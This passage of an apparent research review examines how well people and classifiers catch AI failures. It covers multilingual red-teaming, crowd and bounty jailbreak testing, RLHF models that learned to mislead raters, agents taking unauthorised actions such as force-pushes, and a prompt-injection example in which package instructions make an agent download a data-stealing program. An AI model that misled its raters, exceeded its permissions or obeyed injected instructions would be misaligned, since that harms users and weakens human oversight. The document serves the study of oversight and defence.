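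In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence ran a testing exercise on bias in different languages and cultures. It covered nine countries and nine languages, and people took part both in person and online. Kennedy and colleagues say the results helped build new benchmarks and identify areas for further work, but they don't list the biases that developers had overlooked.

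Early results from a later Singapore challenge suggest that a company testing a model only in English could overestimate how well it resists attack. In one comparison (IMDA, 2026), testers needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get protected information out of a model in English. In Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, a simple question worked immediately. IMDA suggests that the model had seen too little Khmer in training to recognise different ways of referring to the protected information. These observations cover only one task, and IMDA plans to publish a full report later in 2026.

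### What Anthropic's crowdworkers left out

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few studies to compare what a crowd found with what a company's own staff found. Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with early chat models and try to make them say harmful things. At each turn, the crowdworkers saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, which gave Anthropic training data as well as a record of attacks. They made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful.

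The testing was less varied than the number of people suggests. About 50 crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused one sentence and changed a word or two each time, which made financial sense because Anthropic paid most crowdworkers per set of five conversations. Others asked about weapons or drugs, and Anthropic didn't know whether they had the expertise to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

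The researchers then had three reviewers judge a random sample of 1,000 attacks. Attackers and reviewers rated each attack's success on a five-point scale. Their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, agreement rose to 0.49. The number of attacks counted as successful therefore depends heavily on who judges them, as it did at DEF CON.

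Ganguli and colleagues also knew that the crowd had missed some types of attack. Anthropic employees who tested the models informally had found successful ones that didn't appear among the crowd's 38,961 attacks. The crowd never targeted code generation, although the models' training data included Python programs. The researchers could have suggested attacks involving code in the instructions, but they kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity.

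This comparison shows that a large crowd can miss whole categories of failure that a few insiders find. It doesn't show that insiders are better testers overall, because Ganguli and colleagues don't report how many of the crowd's discoveries the insiders would have missed. The models were also far weaker than today's, but crowdworkers' incentives have changed less, since payment per task still rewards speed.

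### How instructions steer a search

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, examined the choice Anthropic had faced over its instructions. They reviewed 38 human red-teaming exercises and 190 automated methods. Some instructions asked for any bad behaviour, while others named a single risk and set out detailed criteria for harm. Two exercises that nominally tested the same system for the same kind of harm could give testers almost entirely different instructions. Some published reports didn't describe the instructions at all.

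The researchers then ran an experiment with AI attackers in place of people. They took the instructions from five real exercises for human testers, including Anthropic's, and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. This produced 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker used every set against five models, and another AI system judged whether the answers were harmful. After excluding technical failures, they had 20,812 results.

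| Feature of the instructions | Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---:|
| Examples of what to look for | None | 14.4% |
| | Included | 21.7% |
| Definition of harm | None | 18.7% |
| | Included | 15.1% |
| Length | Short | 18.0% |
| | Medium | 14.9% |
| | Long | 19.2% |
| Detail about the risk | Broad category | 18.3% |
| | Subcategory | 16.1% |
| | One specific harm | 17.3% |

The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm, with a 22.7% success rate, but for physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, success fell as the instructions became more specific. This may be because naming a well-known danger triggers a well-trained refusal, while a broad instruction lets the attacker look for weaker spots.

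The researchers conclude that an exercise's designers largely decide the range of risks it covers. Their statistical model supports this to some extent. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Finding few failures in some area may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the model.

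It is uncertain how far this applies to human testers, because people get bored, ask organisers questions and ignore instructions. Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations can't replace a study with human participants. Despite the 20,812 results, the evidence on examples and definitions is also limited, because it comes from comparing only five source texts, which differed in other ways too. The researchers found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a stronger AI model as the attacker, and then as the target.

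### Bounties and flaw reports for models in use

A public testing exercise lasts days or weeks, while a company with a standing bounty can receive reports for as long as a model is in use. Software companies have paid outsiders to report security faults for decades. These reports usually describe a vulnerability, a specific weakness that an attacker can exploit.

McGregor and colleagues argue that this model fits AI only partly. They give the example of lawyers who filed court documents containing cases that a chatbot had invented. The lawyers, their clients and the court were all harmed, although nobody had attacked the chatbot. A company that receives a report of one invented case has to work out whether it falls within the error rate that users should already expect or reveals a deeper problem. To do that, it needs a public statement of what its AI model should be able to do and staff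 who understand the subject. At the 2024 event, the judges had to bring in legal experts and look up whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. McGregor and colleagues expect a product with a broader audience to need an even wider range of specialists.

The number of reports is another difficulty, because each one needs something like a small peer review. McGregor and colleagues recommend ranking reporters by their past record, as the bounty platform Bugcrowd does, and publishing accepted reports so that others don't submit the same fault. They also want legal protection for people who test models independently, including models whose makers have no reporting programme. A published report that warns users about a flaw may also help attackers until the company fixes it.

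Gray Swan, a company that runs prize contests for attacking AI models, published results for 22 models from a challenge with the UK AI Security Institute. Contestants' attacks succeeded most often against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, in 4,951 of 76,228 chats (6.49%), compared with 4.23% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Across the 14 models with the highest rates, contestants recorded more than 47,000 successful attacks. The named models among these 14 date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't describe current products.

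A total like 47,000 counts successful chats, and thousands of them may exploit the same weakness. A model's percentage also rises if contestants repeat a working attack to collect points, and falls if they spend a long time experimenting on a difficult model. Since contestants attacked all 22 models in the same event, the figures are better for roughly ranking the models than for estimating any one model's risk.

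### The charge of security theatre

Feffer's 2024 review of red teaming found that none of six early exercises had led a company to withhold its model. Its subtitle includes the phrase "security theatre", which means precautions that look reassuring but do little to make anyone safer. According to the review, red teaming can be valuable, but companies and governments present it as an answer to every risk when they haven't agreed on what it involves, what it must cover or what testers should report.

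Knowing only that thousands of hackers tested a model gives a reader little reason to trust it more. The 2023 challenge had White House backing and eight participating companies, but its results don't show which company's model failed at what. The report on the 139 failures found at CAMLIS stayed unpublished. An exercise can also give a company good publicity whether or not the company fixes anything.

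The organisers' best argument is that when a company tests its own model in private, the same people define what counts as harm, look for it and report the result. Kennedy and colleagues add that company teams may lack the variety of backgrounds needed to notice harms that matter to users elsewhere. The difference between the English and Khmer results in Singapore supports this. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, also told CyberScoop that a company can't do red teaming at scale on its own.

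Opening an exercise to the public doesn't guarantee a varied group of testers. Most of the contestants at the 2024 event tried to get past the content filter, and McGregor and colleagues think they could judge all the reports partly because the hackers had such similar experience. A small minority of Anthropic's large crowd did most of the work. Organisers who want different kinds of findings have to recruit for them, as Singapore did with speakers of nine languages, and give people a reason to try the less popular tasks.

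*To Err is AI* provides the clearest evidence against the criticism that public testing exercises are just for show. The Allen Institute paid people to contradict its claims in public, changed its documentation during the event and published an account of its mistakes. But OLMo is an unusually open model from a nonprofit, and commercial developers have stronger reasons to keep such findings private. Other exercises can fairly be judged by whether the developer publishes what it changed as a result. By that standard, the criticism applies more strongly to the 2023 challenge than to the 2024 one.

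*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that developers combine red teaming with broader testing. It distinguishes a model's immediate output, such as a biased answer, from effects that appear only after long use, such as changes in how people behave or work. A contestant with 50 minutes can find problems in the immediate output but has almost no chance of observing the long-term effects.

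### Estimating what nobody found

None of these exercises yields a catch rate, because nobody knows how many problems the models had. The 2,702 accepted submissions at DEF CON could represent most of the important failures or a tiny fraction of them. Comparing one year's total with another's doesn't show whether models have become safer, because testers who find fewer failures in a newer model may have had less time, stricter judges or narrower instructions. The sampling arithmetic for rare failures can't be used to estimate the total either, since it applies to conversations that resemble ordinary use, and the testers' conversations don't.

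Organisers could roughly estimate how many faults remain unfound by having two teams test the same model separately. Ecologists use this method to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 60 distinct faults and the other finds 40, with 20 on both lists. The second team has found a third of the faults the first team found. If it also found a third of all the faults, there are about 120 in total. The two teams together have found 80, so about 40 remain.

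The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. Real testers tend to find the same easy faults, which makes the overlap larger and the estimated total too low. If 20 of the 40 undiscovered faults appeared only in Khmer and neither team spoke it, the overlap between their lists would not reveal those 20.

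## Experiments in which people judge answers and code with known errors

Experimenters can measure a catch rate only if they already know where the errors are. They can plant errors by hand, which lets them choose the kind of fault and give everyone the same one. Or they can collect the mistakes a model makes on problems with an answer key, such as reading questions that several people have answered without a time limit, or programming problems with dozens of automated tests. Using a model's own mistakes is helpful because they may not resemble the ones a person would think to plant.

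The labels used to score reviewers can themselves be wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 code changes written by AI agents. They labelled a change as wrong if it passed a benchmark's original tests but failed a stricter set. When they rechecked the labels, they changed 11 of the 90. For 32 of the 55 changes still labelled wrong, the stricter test may have required something the original request didn't. A reviewer who accepts one of these changes is scored as having missed a fault, but may be right.

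### What code reviewers found before AI

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) sorted 388 defects reported in nine industrial reviews and 371 reported in 23 student reviews. They found that 75% of the defects had no effect on what the software visibly did but made the code harder to understand or change, as a misleading name would.

*Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar ratio of 75 to 25 among more than 1,400 changes that two open-source projects made during review. Both ratios cover only the defects that reviewers found. Faults in behaviour may make up a quarter of these because reviewers miss most such faults, or because the author had already tested the code and few were left. Mäntylä and Lassenius conclude only that reviewers find problems that running the program can't reveal, and that this matters most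 for software with a long life.

### Two security flaws with the same cause

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people, most of them working in software, review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The researchers told participants that the study was about code review and didn't mention security.

Each participant's code contained one of two security flaws, both caused by the program not checking what the user had entered. In one version, the program inserted the user's text straight into a database query, so an attacker could type part of a query and change what the database returned. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. In the other version, the program accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which users could exploit.

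After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it or saying where it was, and let those who had missed it look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative number |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found the flaw in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

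The reviewers were three times as likely to find the flaw they could recognise from a textbook as the one they had to work out themselves. A catch rate therefore depends on both the reviewer and the kind of flaw, and a team that does well on familiar flaws may do badly on others.

The warning came with a second chance to read the code, so some of the 20 later discoveries might have happened without the warning. But the researchers had also planted an ordinary programming error, which 76 of the 146 participants found on the first reading, and none of the others found it on the second. This suggests that the warning directed people's attention and that rereading alone did little. The warning could also mislead people, as eight of those who never found the negative-number flaw said they had mistaken the ordinary error for the vulnerability.

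### Telling reviewers what to look for

A follow-up experiment separated the effect of instructions from the effect of a second look. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 developers 160 lines of Java that registered users on a website. The code had two flaws. After a database error, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can now break quickly.

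One group received no special instructions. The researchers told the other three to look for security problems, and gave two of those groups a checklist as well. One checklist had 22 questions, and the other had only the seven of those that applied to this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
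| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made detection eight times more likely, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. Across both flaws, the detection rate was 12% for reviewers without the instruction and 54% for those with it, about four and a half times as high.

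Nobody reviewed a clean version of the code, so the experiment doesn't show whether the instruction also leads people to reject sound code. An instruction to look for security flaws may draw attention away from other faults, as happened with the ordinary error in the 2021 experiment.

The participants' comments help explain the low numbers. In the group without security instructions, several people said they had focused on the structure or readability of the code. One had assumed that "there would be some separate security assessment". The only person in that group to notice the password in the log worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. If reviewers like these missed the flaw independently, a team of ten would have only about a one in four chance of catching it.

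Adding a checklist produced no statistically significant improvement, even though both checklists contained questions about the planted flaws. Among people who missed MD5 despite being told to look for security problems, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience. A question about outdated algorithms probably doesn't help someone who doesn't know which ones are outdated. Before the experiment, the researchers showed the code to two security engineers, who found both flaws.

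### Code with a label saying that AI wrote it

Projects that accept AI-written code can label it so that reviewers take more care. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested how reviewers respond to such a label. The study tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years in the industry, while they reviewed four Python files. The files averaged 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes for each.

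People had written all of the code. The researchers took it from versions of two popular open-source projects from before October 2021, when ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot were not yet available. They labeled passages of two to 25 lines as the work of a fictional chatbot and gave a supposed date and prompt for each. Half of the participants saw a given passage with the label and half saw it without, so any difference between the two groups came from the label.

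Participants spent longer looking at labelled code. On one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. On a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds, it added five seconds, and on the simplest passages the difference was negligible.

The researchers also measured how far the eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest that someone is reading line by line, and long jumps suggest skimming. The label did not clearly change the length of the jumps, although many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code but did not examine it more closely.

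We don't know whether the label helped anyone find faults, because the researchers didn't count how many faults people found. They planted faults in every file to make the task realistic, but told participants that they wouldn't assess their performance. The length of eye movements is an indirect measure of scrutiny, because a reviewer who thinks hard about one line doesn't necessarily make shorter eye movements. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more faults, so the extra seconds may have helped.

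The editor also highlighted the label and the code beneath it, which could have drawn people's eyes whatever the label said. Without an equally prominent label naming a human author, the experiment could not separate the effect of the highlighting from the effect of the label's wording.

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and checked whether the code was readable and consistent with the rest of the project, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. If people act on such expectations, a label might change which faults a reviewer catches without changing how many.

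### How training on approval affected raters

The code review experiments used faults that people had chosen, but a model trained with RLHF makes its own errors, and the training can reward wrong answers that look correct to raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether this training makes a model's errors harder for people to see. They describe their work as the first systematic study of the problem in a model that nobody had set out to make deceptive.

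The experiments used two kinds of task. In the first, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). Three to five people working without a time limit had settled the correct answers. In the second task, a model wrote a short program to solve a benchmark problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

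For each task, the researchers first trained a small open model to imitate good examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Human raters are too slow and expensive to score every answer during training, so an automatic substitute scored them. For the reading questions, the researchers tried two substitutes, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about these passages and the other on the general preferences of a public website's users between chatbots' answers. For the programs, they observed that their raters each wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

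The researchers then had people judge answers from before and after the reinforcement learning, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five people hired through the freelance website Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to the reading questions, with three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code on their own tests. The researchers had started with 45 and 20 people and dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. Raters earned more money for correct judgements. They had no AI critic to point out errors, and the programming interface blocked copying so that they couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT.

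| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The first column of figures includes correct answers that raters rejected, while the second covers only wrong answers. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On the reading questions, raters approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers. In one case, their overall error rate was 58.5%, worse than tossing a coin.

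The catch rate on programs fell from about 70% to 52%. Both figures are slightly too high, because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" answers as not approving the program.

The raters put at least as much effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending slightly more time on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two reading experiments and for nine of the ten programmers, so the result didn't depend on a few gullible people. With so few programmers, though, the result for the programming task barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

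The raters' comments show why they missed errors. Before training, the model's arguments often started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, or cited evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics looked relevant. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more convoluted logic, so raters relied more on running tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was easier to reject because the mistake was in a clearly separate function.

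Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only correct answers. These models became more accurate, and raters' approval of wrong answers rose far less than it did after training on the substitutes for human approval. The raters' difficulty therefore came mainly from what the training rewarded, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Raters had three minutes for the reading task, so they would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute just to finish an average passage, before weighing the argument. Wen and colleagues took their time limits from earlier studies and consider them decent. They didn't test how many errors raters would catch if given half an hour.

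### A dispute over how the model was trained

The strongest criticism concerns the training, not the raters. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the model was given only a small part of each passage during training. The code cut passages off so early that, in about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The automatic judge that supplied the reward was never given the passage.

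When neither a model nor its judge has the information needed to answer correctly, the model can only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting models each gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of their answers.

They then reran the training for one of the three experiments, the one with reading questions and general preferences. They gave both the model and the judge the full passage, switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved it. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the model's reward increased. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but perhaps not all of the original result.

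Wen and colleagues replied that the judge's limited information was part of the design, because real raters often can't check a long source either. That is a fair description of many raters. But Wen and colleagues don't mention the cuts or the missing passages in their paper, and they present the training as ordinary RLHF, although a company training a model to answer questions about documents would normally let it read the documents.

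The critics didn't repeat the part of the experiment with human raters, so their results don't show how often people would approve wrong answers from the repaired model. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. The flaws in the programming experiment were milder. The training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to follow.

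The raters' judgements are still good evidence that people with only a few minutes are likely to catch fewer wrong answers when a model argues for them persuasively, however it learned to do so. The raters had the full passage, didn't know which model had written an answer and earned more for being right, yet they approved far more wrong answers when the arguments were better made. The experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model, or that the effect would be as large in current products. The models were small even for 2024, and only ten programmers took part, compared with 1,053 people in a later experiment on approving an agent's commands.

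### From short tasks to a professional's own code

These experiments are fairly close to the real work of raters, many of whom judge unfamiliar material quickly, but less close to that of code reviewers. Braz's team wrote the code for both experiments so that nobody would already know it. This makes the groups comparable, but it removes an advantage that professionals normally have. Someone who has worked on a program for years can open the related files, ask the author a question and remember what went wrong last time.

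Participants' explanations suggest that familiarity with the software would have prevented only some of their misses. One developer had noticed MD5 but expected that another part of the software could replace it with something safer, which a reviewer who knew the software could have checked. But many others didn't know that MD5 was unsafe, and familiarity with a project wouldn't have taught them that. In both experiments, years of experience as a developer had no detectable effect on whether participants found the flaws. The 2021 participants who reviewed code more often did find more, but the 2022 experiment showed no such pattern.

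Other features of the experiments probably make people look better than they would at work. The researchers asked participants to take the task seriously, and participants knew that someone would examine their reviews. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment finished it, and they may have been the more conscientious ones. Every file contained a fault, whereas most changes at work are harmless, and people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

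These influences work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their sizes, so a figure such as 21% or 61% isn't a reliable estimate of a professional team's catch rate. The differences between groups are more likely to hold for professional teams, especially the large effect of telling people what to look for. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed developers and classified hundreds of their review comments. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing code, but the reviews dealt with defects less than expected and did more to spread knowledge within the team. Everyday review may therefore be more like the group that received no security instructions than the groups that did.

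Some practitioners in the eye-tracking study said they read a change less thoroughly when it comes from a senior colleague or someone they know.

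## An experiment on approving an agent's commands

Anthropic tested how often people stop a dangerous command at a permission prompt. It ran the test before August 2026, when it made auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, the default. It published the results in a blog post, together with data on how customers use the product.

### What the testers did

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with a coding agent in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured.

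Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because the displayed command never ran.

The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The auto mode classifier, an AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

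Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Research on vigilance predicts this decline among testers, although Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show each dangerous command. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, haste would explain part of the difference. Approval fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

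### What a second approval would have added

Anthropic also compared the decisions one by one. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
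| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve a command before it ran would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The human check would have caught six more commands, but testers would still have had to answer all the prompts.

If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught six, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to catch too. It's unclear how far this holds for other commands, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different ones it used. If it used only ten, one command that the classifier always allowed could account for nearly all of the classifier's misses.

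### Whether people would do better at work

The testers had no stake in the code. Someone who believes a test environment is disposable might reasonably approve a deletion there that they would refuse at work. Nobody told the testers to look for danger either, and such an instruction helped reviewers a great deal in the password experiment by Braz's team. A similar improvement here would still leave people well behind the classifier, but Anthropic did not report testing a group with that instruction.

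It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. They are described as "professional testers" in the post but as "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools.

In two other experiments, people with nothing at stake caught far more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt refused 45% of the requests that broke instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying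 a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

Having no stake in the outcome therefore can't by itself explain the 13.6% rate. In the two smaller experiments, participants only had to answer prompts, and they should have refused between 39% and 50% of the actions. Anthropic's testers also had coding to do and saw one planted command per session, which is closer to ordinary use.

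The smaller experiments also measured false alarms. With the ordinary prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 8.3% of harmless requests, and Yan's participants refused about 6% of the actions the task required. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for its testers, so some of the 143 refusals may have come from people who refused many prompts and happened to refuse this one. The testers' 5% catch rate late in a session isn't far above the 3% of prompts that customers refuse in everyday use. Few of the testers may still have been reading the commands by then.

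Anthropic sells the product and benefits when customers let it run for longer. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which gives some protection against bias, but the post doesn't list the commands or identify who wrote them. If the commands came from the same categories of danger that the classifier was built to block, the comparison favoured the classifier. The gap is so large that these problems probably don't reverse it for obviously dangerous commands, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate of what a careful developer would catch in their own project.

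### The classifier's record on less obvious dangers

A command that replaces the text of an unrelated prompt is probably easier to recognise as wrong than one that an agent devises while trying to help. In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that its own employees' agents had attempted without permission. The classifier missed 17% of them, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample included only actions that an employee had refused or that had been flagged afterwards, so it left out any that went unnoticed.

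In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's existing history.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter missed 6.6% of the 52 actions and wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower check of everything the filter stopped reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for another way.

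In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the permitted targets or the acceptable risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier.

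| What the classifier judged | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clearly dangerous commands, August experiment | 11% | Not reported |
| 52 real unauthorised actions, March | 17% | – |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, March | 5.7% | – |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by employees, March | – | 0.4% |
| 160 actions on ambiguous requests, Ji and colleagues | 70.3% | 31.9% |

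Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Anthropic's to the kind of task, not to an error by Anthropic. They tested the version of the classifier available in April, and Anthropic has since strengthened it. In a trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate against synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

No one has tested people on the same ambiguous requests. People might do better than the classifier, since a user knows what they meant by "clean up", which the classifier has to infer.

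Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He is more worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a software package's instructions could tell the agent to download "model files" before running the tests, using a program that steals data. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop this, and would rather limit what an agent can reach. None of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against three Claude models in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, but he wants more independent confirmation of that result.

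The text of such a command looks harmless to a person as well. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives `make clean && make` as an example of the general problem. This command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show.

### How customers use permission prompts

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. By August the figure was 97%. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, which in practice permits almost anything.

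62% of users had either told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command or used the mode that turns off the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

Some of these choices may be sensible, for instance in a disposable test environment. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide on permissions. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so tools shouldn't treat them as a stable preference. A user who clicks "don't ask again" late in a long session may be making a permanent decision when they are paying the least attention.

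### Harm in manual and automatic sessions

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0 to 10, with 7 representing something like deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual sessions also had a higher rate at every other severity level the company tested.

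This comparison, unlike the experiment, involves real projects and real damage. But users choose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when the agent reviews pull requests on his behalf.

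Such choices could produce the whole difference. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions on live systems and 1% of other flagged sessions, whichever check is in use. If live systems account for 60% of flagged manual sessions and 15% of flagged auto mode sessions, the overall rates of serious harm are 6.4% for manual sessions and about 2.4% for auto mode. Those shares are invented, and Anthropic doesn't report the real ones or say that it adjusted for the kind of work.

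The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and the post doesn't explain what triggers a flag. If the monitoring flags dangerous attempts that the classifier then blocked, the auto mode group will contain more sessions in which no dangerous action was carried out. Anthropic doesn't report checking the model's grades against human grades. A grader that resembles the classifier might make the same mistake of counting an action as requested when the user never agreed to it.

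Because so many allow-rules were in place, some of the harmful actions in the manual-approval sessions may have run without prompting a person for approval. The comparison is therefore better evidence about manual mode as customers set it up than about human judgement.

### Plans, prompts and where to ask

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rejection rate for permission prompts. Anthropic treats this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than permission prompts.

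That is plausible, but the two rates measure different things. Someone may reject a safe plan because they want another design, and changing course is easy before any work is done. Plans may also be wrong much more often than single commands are dangerous.

The contrast shows that users don't approve everything by reflex. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they want. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study based their decisions partly on an action's scope and whether it fitted the task. A single-line command often shows neither, but it is the most common kind of prompt in current products, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of damaged files and found that uninformative prompts were part of the problem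 in 31 of them.

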